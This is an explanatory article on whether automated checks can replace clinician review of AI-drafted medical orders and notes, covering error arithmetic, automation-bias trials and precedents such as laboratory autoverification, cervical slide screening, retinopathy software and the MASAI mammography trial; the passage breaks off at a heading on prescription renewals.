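# Replacing human review with automated verification of AI output in high-stakes decisions

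## What would it mean for automated checks to replace human review?

Hospitals use AI systems to draft visit notes, replies to patients, diagnoses, and orders for tests and drugs. Some of these drafts are wrong, and the usual safeguard is for a clinician to read each one before anyone acts on it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI output (Toro-Tobon, *Clinician in the loop*, 2026). Toro-Tobon says this recommendation rests on a fragile assumption that clinicians can reliably catch the errors of complex software while also caring for patients.

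With automated verification, software rather than the clinician would check the draft for errors, by applying rules, comparing the draft with the patient's record, or using a second AI model. The clinician would still accept, change or reject the draft and be responsible for the result.

### Producing, searching and deciding

A potassium order is a good example because the right answer is easy to state. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulated hospital record system for testing AI agents, with tasks written by physicians. In one task, the agent looks up a patient's latest potassium level and, if it is low, orders a replacement dose. The dose is 10 milliequivalents (mEq, the usual unit for potassium) by mouth for every 0.1 mEq per litre below 3.5. A patient at 3.2 is 0.3 below that threshold, so the correct order is 30 mEq.

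This can go wrong in many ways. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) copied correct runs of the MedAgentBench tasks, along with some additional potassium and magnesium cases, and planted one error in each copy. The errors included the wrong patient, a dose ten times too large (300 mEq for the patient above), milligrams in place of milliequivalents, and a drug order for someone whose lab result was normal. In another type of error, the agent places the order without looking up the lab result. The finished order can then look ordinary, and a human or automated reviewer who sees only the order cannot detect the error.

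Getting from the lab result to the patient involves three jobs. The first is producing the order, which the AI system, the generator, does here. The second is checking the order for errors, also known as defect detection, which here means opening the record, confirming the patient's identity, finding the 3.2, and redoing the multiplication. The third is deciding whether to act, which can depend on more than whether the draft contains errors. Even if the dose is correct, the physician may prefer to repeat the blood test first, or to give the potassium by another route because the patient is vomiting.

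"Human in the loop" usually means that the same person checks the AI's output for errors and decides what to do with it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) defines it as an approach in which people take part by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the single term "error detection" for both identifying inadequate behaviour and deciding whether to override it. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality research, describes the clinician as the "final filter" who reviews AI output and then accepts, rejects or revises it.

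*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) observes that the person supervising an algorithm is often the last one able to affect the outcome, so the role of correcting errors tends to overlap with the role of taking responsibility for them. But correcting errors is only one of nine roles the paper lists that a regulator might want a human to play. A person may also be there to take over when the system breaks down, to give reasons for a decision, to protect the dignity of the people it affects, or to slow things down. The paper criticizes policymakers for rarely specifying which of these they want. If they only want fewer errors, they can test whether a person or a program finds more of them, but the result would not settle whether a program can replace a person who is there to answer for the decision.

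### Four ways to divide the work

With the jobs separated, there are four main ways to assign them.

| Arrangement | Who searches for errors | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided review | The physician | The physician, on every order |
| Assisted review | The physician, with a checker's help | The physician, on every order |
| Delegated search | The checker | The physician, on every order |
| Unreviewed action | A checker, or nobody | The software; a person can at most step in |

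Under unaided review, the AI drafts the potassium order and the physician does all the checking herself. She opens the chart, sees a potassium level of 3.2, works out a dose of 30 mEq, and signs the order if it matches. If the draft is for 300 mEq, the patient could get that dose unless she notices the error.

Assisted review adds a checker, meaning any automated process that examines the generator's output for errors. It might mark the 300 as inconsistent with the lab result. The physician still has to review the rest of the order herself, and when the checker raises no warning, she has to search as carefully as before. People tend to relax when a machine flags nothing, which is one form of automation bias, so they can come to rely on the checker in place of their own review without anyone having decided that they should.

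Delegated search makes that change deliberate. The checker retrieves the potassium result, recomputes the dose and matches the patient's identity. The physician receives the order with the findings, which may be that the checks found no discrepancy or that the draft has 300 mEq where the rule gives 30. Without repeating the search, she considers whether this patient should have potassium now, and signs or refuses the order.

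*DIASENTINEL* (2026), a system for diabetes risk screening, comes close to this. Its checks compare a generated report with the facts in the patient's record. The panel of results stays collapsed when every check passes and opens automatically when one fails, showing the report's statement next to what the record supports. In one demonstration, the developers altered a report to state that a patient's fasting glucose was rising when the record had it as stable, and the panel displayed the conflict. The physician then presses "accept" or "override". A hospital could use the same software for assisted review or delegated search, depending on what it expects of the physician when the panel stays closed.

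A similar division of work exists outside medicine. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) describes a framework for checking AI-produced research results, including those from unattended runs. Before the run, a person sets the claims and the conditions for accepting them. The tools then check the claims and leave a record that directs the person to inconclusive results and to claims on which the tools disagree. At the end, the person accepts or rejects the verdicts.

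Under unreviewed action, the potassium order goes to the pharmacy as soon as the AI completes it or a checker passes it. The physician may find out from the chart that evening. Crootof and colleagues describe a real case from public administration. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud, mailed them questionnaires, charged those who did not respond and began to garnish their wages, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong. The error rate was lower when a human reviewer had taken part, but still 44%.

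### Why delegated search gets mistaken for unreviewed action

Replacing human review with automated verification means delegating the search for errors. People often mistake this delegated search for unreviewed action, since in both cases no human has looked for errors before the drug reaches the patient. The difference is whether the order can go ahead without a human decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) calls a required approval a "gate", because nothing happens without the person's contribution, and a chance to veto a "switch", because the process runs by default unless the person diverts it. If the potassium order waits for the physician's signature, she is a gate, however routine her signing has become. She is a switch if the order goes out after ten minutes unless she cancels it, and on a busy ward many orders will then go out without anyone having looked at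 them.

Official terminology does not always distinguish between these. The American Medical Association (AMA) classifies medical AI for its procedure codes using a taxonomy called *CPT Appendix S*, which a panel revised in May 2026. The taxonomy applies the word "autonomous" to software whose recommendation a physician must implement or reject, software that leaves a reasonable opportunity to cancel an impending action, and software that starts treatment and continues unless a physician intervenes. By Baum and Laux's test, only the first has a gate.

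Public debate also blurs this distinction. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 opinion piece in the medical journal JAMA, holds that AI alone will probably outperform both physicians and physician–AI teams at cognitive medical tasks, and that humans who step in to correct it are likely to make the results worse. That is an argument for letting AI act without human review. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, took the other side in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), saying that physicians "have to be in the loop". Delegated search doesn't fit either position very well, because the physician's approval is still required but her role is not to correct the AI's calculations.

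Some systems combine automated checks with human review. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) describes a diagnostic classifier whose output is checked by fixed rules. The rules defer a case to a person if the classifier's confidence is low, the evidence in the text does not support the diagnosis, or the language of the note makes an error more likely. Otherwise they accept the diagnosis automatically. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) provides statistical guarantees for a similar type of scheme. In its test on financial questions, the share of answers released without human review rose from 2.5% to about 24% as experts supplied more judgments for calibration, and around 1.2% of the released answers were wrong, against a permitted 5%. In both designs, people review the deferred cases and the rest take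 effect without review. A hospital could handle potassium orders this way, and it might work well, but the checker would make the final decision on every order it passed, whereas under delegated search the physician decides on those orders too.

### Counting the errors that get through

Comparing the arrangements requires measuring how well the checker, whether a person or a program, finds errors. The miss rate is the share of real errors that the checker fails to flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags as wrong. Neither rate means much without the other. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) explains that a reviewer who rejected everything would appear to have perfect detection.

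Checkers that do better on one of the two rates often do worse on the other. Ghafouri tested six language models as checkers on the planted errors. One model missed 4% of the errors but flagged 14% of the correct runs when it could see the full record of each run. A smaller model from the same family flagged 1% of the correct runs but missed 29% of the errors.

An error that passes every check and takes effect is an escaped error. When a single checker does the searching, the basic formula is:

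escaped error rate = generator's error rate × checker's miss rate

Suppose 5% of the AI's potassium orders are wrong and the checker misses 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 orders, 500 are wrong and the checker flags 450 of those. The other 50, or 0.5% of all orders, are escaped errors that reach patients.

The formula assumes that the physician, who is no longer searching for errors, catches none of the 50 missed errors and acts correctly on all 450 valid warnings. If she dismissed a tenth of the valid warnings, another 45 errors would get through and the escaped error rate would almost double, to 0.95%. The miss rate also has to be measured on errors this generator actually makes, because a rate measured on planted errors will be too low if the checker is weakest where the generator is weakest. Finally, the formula counts every error equally, although a tenfold overdose can kill a patient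 and a mislabelled field may do no harm.

The formula omits false alarms, but they determine how much work is left for the physician. If the same checker has a false alarm rate of 3%, it flags 285 of the 9,500 correct orders, so she sees 735 warnings, of which 61% are real. If the generator improves until only 1% of its orders are wrong, the checker produces 387 warnings, of which only 23% are real. Ghafouri's figures for the strongest of the six models are close to this: 63% of warnings would be real if 5% of runs contained errors, and 25% if 1% did. A better generator therefore makes each warning less likely to be real, and a physician who has learned that three in four are false may start dismissing the real ones too.

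The same formula applies to unaided review, with the physician's miss rate in place of the checker's. If she missed 30% of the wrong orders, 1.5% of all orders would be escaped errors. Whether 0.5% is good enough therefore depends partly on how many errors physicians miss when they review orders unaided.

### The case for the change, and the objections

One argument for delegated search is that AI systems can produce drafts faster than people can read them. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) identifies checking as the bottleneck in scientific work, because people can check AI results only to a very limited extent. The problem is worse for software teams because, as Jarmak (2026) notes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reviewers in large organisations were already scarce before AI agents began proposing changes.

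Cost is closely related. If checking the potassium order properly takes the physician as long as writing it, the AI has saved her nothing.

Human reviewers are also fallible. *One note in three* (2026), a census of errors in AI-written clinical notes, cites a vendor's preprint in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of notes and the vendor's automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. The vendor has an interest in that result, and the gap measures human misses only to the extent that the extra findings were real errors. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes from other studies of human review that organisations should assign people to specification, exceptions, evaluation and accountability, and automate the rest "explicitly rather than implicitly".

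The first of three main objections to replacing human review with automated checks is that the checker may share the generator's errors, especially when both are language models. *Position* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model checking its own work will reproduce, rather than detect, an error that training has consistently built in.

A checker also has nothing to compare some claims with. If the patient has been taking potassium tablets at home and nobody recorded it, the order for 30 mEq will agree with the record and still be wrong.

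The last objection is legal. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. According to *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), FDA guidance calls for software to let clinicians review the basis for each recommendation before they make the final decision. A physician who signs the potassium order without checking it for errors may not be following those rules.

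## How reliably do people find errors in AI output?

A clinician who checks AI drafts all day is monitoring a machine that is usually right. People doing this kind of work are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to overlook what it fails to flag, when their own judgment would have caught the error. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that researchers first described this bias in aviation and later found it among clinicians using decision software.

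### Why reviewers miss errors in plain view

Automation bias leads to mistakes of commission and of omission. A physician makes a mistake of commission if she signs an order for 300 mEq of potassium because that dose was in the draft. She makes a mistake of omission if she overlooks a dangerous drug interaction because the software raised no warning. These mistakes count as automation bias only if she would have done better without the software, so an experiment needs a comparison group to show the bias.

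AHRQ lists several related problems. Automation complacency means monitoring a system poorly, especially a highly reliable one. If a model rarely errs, clinicians may become less watchful over time (psychologists call this a vigilance decrement) and miss its few errors. A plausible suggestion can also keep clinicians from considering less common diagnoses, and they may check output less carefully when it agrees with what they already suspected.

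A reviewer's miss rate depends partly on how often the generator is wrong. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of human review, states that people check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of those errors. A physician who checks orders against the chart will find mistakes fairly often if one order in 20 is wrong, but if one in 1,000 is wrong, she can go for weeks without finding any and conclude from experience that checking is a waste of time.

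Suppose an AI that drafts orders improves from 5% wrong orders to 1%, and the physician reviewing them relaxes, so her miss rate rises from 30% to 60%. The errors she misses fall from 1.5% of orders to 0.6%. Patients are safer, and would be even if she stopped reviewing, since only 1% of orders would be wrong. But her review now prevents errors in only 0.4% of orders, down from 3.5%, and takes the same reading time if she still opens every draft.

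### Experiments with wrong advice

People were missing computer errors before language models. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultation, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted the computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases and did not accept it in the rest. In 10%, accepting it led to unnecessary rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

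*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists rated mammograms much less accurately when they were given wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

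The most direct evidence on language models comes from a randomized trial in *NEJM AI*, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026). The trial recruited 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual references. Half of the physicians received unmodified recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from then graded the reasoning, including the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence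 for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

The group given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% on this score, and the group given flawed ones averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the narrower measure of whether the physician's first-choice diagnosis was right, the groups scored 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

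These averages include the three cases in which the advice was sound. If the whole loss fell on the three cases with flawed advice, the physicians' accuracy on those was between 54% and 62%. So the training did not protect them from the flawed advice, but they still got the diagnosis right in more than half of those cases.

The trial had no group without AI, so its gap of 14 to 18 points is between physicians given bad advice and physicians given good advice. Some of that gap is the loss of correct help, and a physician working alone might have scored somewhere in between. Other work suggests that bad advice is itself harmful. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarizes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below the unaided level, and correct ones made an accurate decision about ten times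 as likely.

These figures are hard to apply to a hospital ward. The experimenters made the advice wrong in 30% to 50% of cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. If people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, the real miss rates are probably higher. On the other hand, a physician on the ward can talk to the patient. The participants were also making diagnoses with advice available, which is somewhat different from checking a finished order against a chart.

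### What clinicians say they check

People can't find errors in a draft they don't read. For *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, between January and March 2026 and analysed answers from 126 physicians, residents, nurses and public health specialists. Of these, 56 used generative AI, mostly ChatGPT, at least weekly for clinical documents, mostly referral letters and discharge papers.

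The 56 regular users said they verified an average of 70.3% of outputs line by line before putting them in the record. Of these users, 36 (64.3%) had come across at least one clinically relevant error, which the questionnaire defined as one that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety if uncorrected. Users who trusted the tools more tended to check less, though the correlation was modest (−0.31). Worry about factual errors was about as common among users (73.2%) as among everyone else (77.1%), so people can know that these systems make mistakes and still leave almost a third of the output unchecked.

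A reviewer who reads 70% of the drafts and finds 80% of the errors in them finds 56% of all errors, assuming the unread drafts contain errors as often as the ones she reads. Most of the 44% she misses are in drafts she didn't read. Clinicians may, however, skip the drafts that matter least.

Self-reports can show that users don't check everything, but not how well they check. People tend to overestimate their diligence, so 70% may be too high, and someone who reads a document line by line can still miss a wrong dose. The 64.3% counts only people who noticed an error. Someone who had signed ten wrong letters without noticing would truthfully answer that she had never seen one. The link between trust and checking could also run in either direction, since people who check more will find more errors and may trust the tool less as a result. The data come from 56 users at one hospital, most of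 whom used a consumer chatbot in a browser.

### People with AI compared with AI alone

Another test of human review is whether adding a person improves on the AI's own result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, in medicine and many other fields. It expressed differences in standard deviations so that studies with different scoring could be averaged. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On a test with a standard deviation of ten points, that would be a loss of 2.3 points.

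The average combines gains on some tasks with losses on others. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. One set of experiments within the analysis used the same interface for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time at recognizing birds, compared with 81% for people and 90% for people with AI. The AI was also right 73% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, but people were right only 55% of the time, and people with AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the AI.

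In over 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. If people had changed only wrong answers, the combination could not have scored below the AI. In the experiments where it did, people must have replaced correct answers with wrong ones often enough to outweigh the errors they fixed. Such false alarms can lower the score even when people miss few of the AI's errors. In medicine, a physician who changes a correct dose to a wrong one can do as much harm as one who misses a wrong dose.

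Most of those experiments predate ChatGPT, but newer studies show the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is less certain than the first because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included AI working alone, and the human audits of the agents' work were small.

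*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) reports that, in a meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues (2026) in *npj Digital Medicine*, teams of clinicians and language models did not reliably outperform the better of the two alone. According to *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, early randomized trials offer only limited and mixed support even for the smaller claim that a language model makes clinicians' own diagnoses more accurate in realistic settings.

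These results measure overall task performance, so they may not apply to error checking. Diagnosing a patient and checking whether a dose matches a lab value require different abilities, and physicians may well be better than the model at one and worse at the other. Splitting the work may help. In *AutoAnalysis*, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this finding was exploratory and the experiments also differed in other ways. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that fixed such a split in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

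### More output for the same reviewers

Even if reviewers were excellent, there might not be enough of them. Naito calculates the number of undetected errors by multiplying the escaped error rate by the volume of output.

If the volume of AI output triples while the error rate halves, and reviewers miss the same share of errors, the number of undetected errors rises by half (3 × ½ = 1.5). For example, if 5% of 10,000 potassium orders are wrong and a physician misses 30% of the wrong ones, 150 errors get through. If 2.5% of 30,000 orders are wrong and the physician still misses 30% of them, 225 get through.

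This assumes that she reviews the extra orders as carefully as the first ones. According to Naito, she can do that only if the number of orders times the review time per order does not exceed the time she has. If she was already at her limit and now reads only a third of the 30,000 orders as carefully as before, she catches 175 of the 750 errors and misses 575, almost four times as many as at the start. She could instead skim everything, but shorter reviews are worse. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners have fewer hours per application after a promotion. Promoted examiners search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less valid on average.

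Hiring more reviewers helps only temporarily if the amount of output to review keeps compounding. At 30% growth a year, doubling the number of reviewers once offsets 2.6 years of growth.

It is debatable how much of this applies to hospitals. Naito's argument is about systems that anyone can submit to, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. He explicitly excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because the number of diagnoses depends on the number of patients. The same is true of a hospital's potassium orders. But AI can still produce more text per patient, through longer notes and replies to messages that once went unanswered, and the argument applies to some extent there.

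In the example, undetected errors rise by half, but the risk per order halves, from 1.5% to 0.75%. Naito argues that when mistakes are severe, society's tolerance depends on the absolute number of failures. That seems right if the extra output is unnecessary. But the risk per order is the better guide if the extra 20,000 orders are treatments that patients needed and would otherwise have gone without, or would have got from a tired resident who also makes mistakes.

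Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school describe what they call a human-AI contracting paradox, in which an organization must pay more to keep people checking an AI as the AI becomes more reliable. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists alternatives that a rational manager may prefer, including delaying the better AI, accepting its occasional failures without oversight, or choosing a less reliable system because it keeps people attentive.

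Suppose a reviewer earns a bonus for each order that turns out correct, and a careful check always finds any error but takes effort she values at $1. When 5% of orders are wrong, checking raises her chance of the bonus by five percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $20 to make checking worthwhile. When 1% are wrong, it must be at least $100, and she collects it on almost every order. Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that any payment that depends only on the accuracy of the final output must grow without limit as AI errors become rarer, although it may grow more slowly than in this simple scheme.

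Their remedy is to plant errors. If the employer inserts a known mistake into 5% of orders and pays $20 for each one caught, a reviewer can expect to earn a dollar per order by checking, however good the AI is, and the employer can expect to pay the same amount. The planted mistakes have to resemble the AI's natural ones, or reviewers will learn to tell them apart. A hospital would also have to ensure that a planted overdose never reached a patient.

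Most physicians are not paid piece rates, and they also have professional duties and malpractice suits to consider. The model includes none of this. Bastani and Cachon warn managers that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when the AI rarely fails. Vigilance research also suggests this, but the payment models assume a reviewer who weighs only money and effort.

### When people do catch errors

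Defenders of human review can fairly answer that most of these results come from people reviewing in poor conditions, and that reviewers will catch more errors if they have time, form their own view before seeing the AI's, and are shown the evidence.

Reviewers probably need time to find errors, as the evidence on patent examiners suggests, but time alone isn't enough. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, flawed recommendations still misled physicians who had over 12 minutes per case.

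Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians judge first, or in parallel with the model, and treat disagreement as a warning sign. This makes sense because a physician who has already written down 30 mEq will notice a draft that has 300. But the model also has to answer without seeing her answer. Amoei and colleagues cite a reanalysis of 58 cases from a randomized trial, in which the model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second and in 3% when it answered first. Judging first also requires the clinician to do the work herself, which may be worthwhile for a difficult diagnosis but would defeat the purpose of having the AI write a visit note.

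The evidence on whether explanations help people is mixed. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but were associated with larger gains over people working alone in the 2026 one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify, which suggests that a link to the lab result might help more than a paragraph of justification.

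One intervention has worked in a randomized trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training evaluated six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating that averaged the verdicts of three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The physicians did better when automated ratings helped direct their attention, although the trial can't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the benchmark figure.

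That result favours assisted review, but it doesn't show how the three models would have done without the physicians. Even weak review prevents harm. If 500 orders in 10,000 are wrong and a physician misses 40% of them, she still stops 300 bad orders. If the hospital tells her to stop searching, those 300 will go through unless the checker finds them. If all errors count equally, the checker is an improvement only if it misses fewer than 40% of the errors in the same orders. But a checker that finds 400 of the 500 could easily leave patients worse off if it lets through tenfold overdoses that she would have spotted at a glance.

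## Where does medicine already act on machine output without prior human review?

Hospital laboratories have let software release routine results for decades, so a physician may sign an order after looking up a potassium level that no one has checked. Some screening programmes let software decide which slides or eye photographs a person needs to see. Utah is now testing whether software can renew prescriptions, and write new ones, without a physician's prior approval.

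### Laboratory results

Laboratory autoverification is the closest existing parallel to delegating the search for errors to software. For example, an analyser measures the potassium in a blood sample, and separate software checks the measurement before it goes to the chart. Technologists used to check every result themselves, but with autoverification they see only those that fail a rule.

Some rules apply to the measured value itself. Every analyser is accurate only within a certain range, and the software holds any result outside that range so that a technologist can dilute the sample or run it again. The software also holds values that are barely compatible with life.

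Other rules use warnings from the instrument about problems such as a clot, an air bubble or too little blood in the tube. One common warning is for haemolysis, the bursting of red blood cells. These cells contain far more potassium than the fluid around them, so a haemolysed sample can make a patient with low potassium look normal.

The software also compares each result with the patient's previous one, which laboratories call a delta check. If the patient's potassium was 3.4 yesterday, a reading of 3.2 passes but a reading of 6.8 fails, because either the patient has become very ill overnight or the blood is someone else's. Comparing results from the same tube can expose other errors. A high potassium with a very low calcium suggests contamination with EDTA, an additive in some collection tubes that binds calcium and often comes as a potassium salt.

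*Autoverification in a core clinical chemistry laboratory at an academic medical center* (Krasowski et al., 2014) covers 13 years in which the share of results that software released without a technologist's review rose from 40% to 99.5%. The software released even many critical values, which are results so abnormal that the laboratory must alert a clinician. Its rules also caught rare problems that a tired person might miss, such as an albumin level higher than the total protein level. This is impossible because albumin is part of the total, and the usual cause was a bubble or a short sample.

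Those percentages measure how much human review the rules save. The rate of missed errors is harder to know because laboratories don't normally repeat tests after releasing the results. For example, if a nurse swaps the tubes of two patients who both have a potassium of about 4, both results can pass every check.

Laboratories decide which rules to use and how strict to make them. The College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, requires the laboratory's director to approve the rules and the staff to validate them before use and after any change that could affect them. Validation typically means running results that should trigger each rule through the software and comparing its decisions with those of experienced staff.

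### Cervical slides

A technologist who reads a cervical smear searches tens of thousands of cells for a few abnormal ones, and most slides have none. In 1998 the FDA approved the AutoPap Primary Screening System, later sold as the BD FocalPoint, which scores slides by how likely they are to contain abnormal cells. The laboratory can file the lowest-scoring slides, up to 25% of the total, without human review. People read all the others, and the system selects at least 15% of slides for a second human reading.

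Approval rested on a study of about 25,000 slides by Wilbur and colleagues (1998), *The AutoPap system for primary screening in cervical cytology*. Laboratories found more of the abnormal slides with the system than with their ordinary practice, even though nobody read the slides it had exempted. This was possible because technologists were missing abnormal slides too, and the system's ranking showed them which slides to examine more closely.

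A later British trial, MAVARIC, was less favourable. Kitchener and colleagues (2011) compared automation-assisted with manual reading in samples from 73,266 women, using two commercial systems. Automation-assisted reading was 8% less sensitive, in relative terms, than manual reading for detecting tissue-confirmed precancer of grade 2 or worse, and the investigators advised against it for primary screening.

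The exempted slides seem to have caused little of that loss. Kitchener and colleagues judged the "no further review" category very reliable, and calculated that it would miss under 1% of the precancers if laboratories used it only for routine screening samples. More of the loss probably came from slides that people examined. In assisted reading, the software picks out a small number of fields on the slide, and the technologist examines the rest only if something in those fields looks wrong. A technologist who is shown only normal fields from an abnormal slide will therefore pass it. The fully automated part of the system may have been safer than the part where a person relied on the software's selection.

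Many countries have since begun screening first for human papillomavirus, which causes nearly all cervical cancer, so far fewer slides now need to be read.

### Eye photographs

Autoverification and slide screening clear the easy cases and leave the rest to specialists, but autonomous retinopathy detection also reports abnormal results. Diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina, often long before the patient notices, and treatment works best early. In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect this damage in primary care without a specialist interpreting the images.

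The software can return only a few results. Clinic staff photograph both eyes, and the software reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that she does not and should repeat the test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no diagnosis, and the staff try again or refer her.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The trial compared the system's results with a reference standard, the answers treated as correct. Graders at a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin set this standard using wider images and retinal scans that experienced photographers had taken of the same patients. The graders did not know the software's results.

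Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software found 173 of them (87%). It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (90%). Of the 581 people it cleared to wait a year, 25 (4%) should have seen a specialist.

An AI test that works alone and misses 13% of retinopathy cases can still find more cases than referral to a specialist, because many people with diabetes don't get the recommended eye examination. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomized 164 young people with diabetes in the ACCESS trial. All of those offered the AI test at their diabetes clinic completed it, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist. At those completion rates, if 100 people had retinopathy, the AI test would find 87 of them, while a perfect specialist examination would find 22. The test has to beat the care patients would actually get, which is much easier than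 beating a careful specialist.

Autonomous retinopathy testing is now an accepted option in the United States. The FDA has cleared competing products, including EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. The AMA has had a procedure code for the testing since 2021, and the American Diabetes Association's standards of care allow it for screening.

However, one product's results do not carry over to another. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Systems* (Lee et al., 2021) compared seven algorithms on photographs from 23,724 US veterans. Their sensitivities ranged from 51% to 86%, so the least sensitive would have missed about half of the patients who needed referral. A hospital therefore needs a validation of the product it is buying, preferably on patients and cameras like its own.

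### Mammograms

The largest randomized test of AI in screening is MASAI, a Swedish trial of mammography in almost 106,000 women. A radiologist still read every examination, although the trial is often cited as evidence that AI can replace radiologists.

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read all the others. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on images with higher scores. The AI replaced the second reading for most women and helped with the first.

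Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. This outcome does not depend on any reader's opinion of the images. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (82 cases) and 1.76 with standard double reading (93 cases), a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

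The trial was designed to rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so. It doesn't establish that AI reduced them, since the confidence interval includes increases of up to 18%. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. An earlier analysis of the same trial, by Hernström and colleagues (2025), found that radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group and detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group.

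This is better evidence than there is for almost any other medical AI, and it supports having software do the second check. But it can't show what would happen if nobody read the low-risk mammograms, because the trial had no group without a radiologist. The single radiologist who read them may have caught cancers that the score missed.

MASAI also complicates the discouraging average results that Vaccaro and colleagues found for people working with AI, although it compared AI-supported screening with reading by two radiologists, not with AI alone. The trial assigned a second radiologist to the scans with the highest risk.

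### Doctronic's prescription renewals

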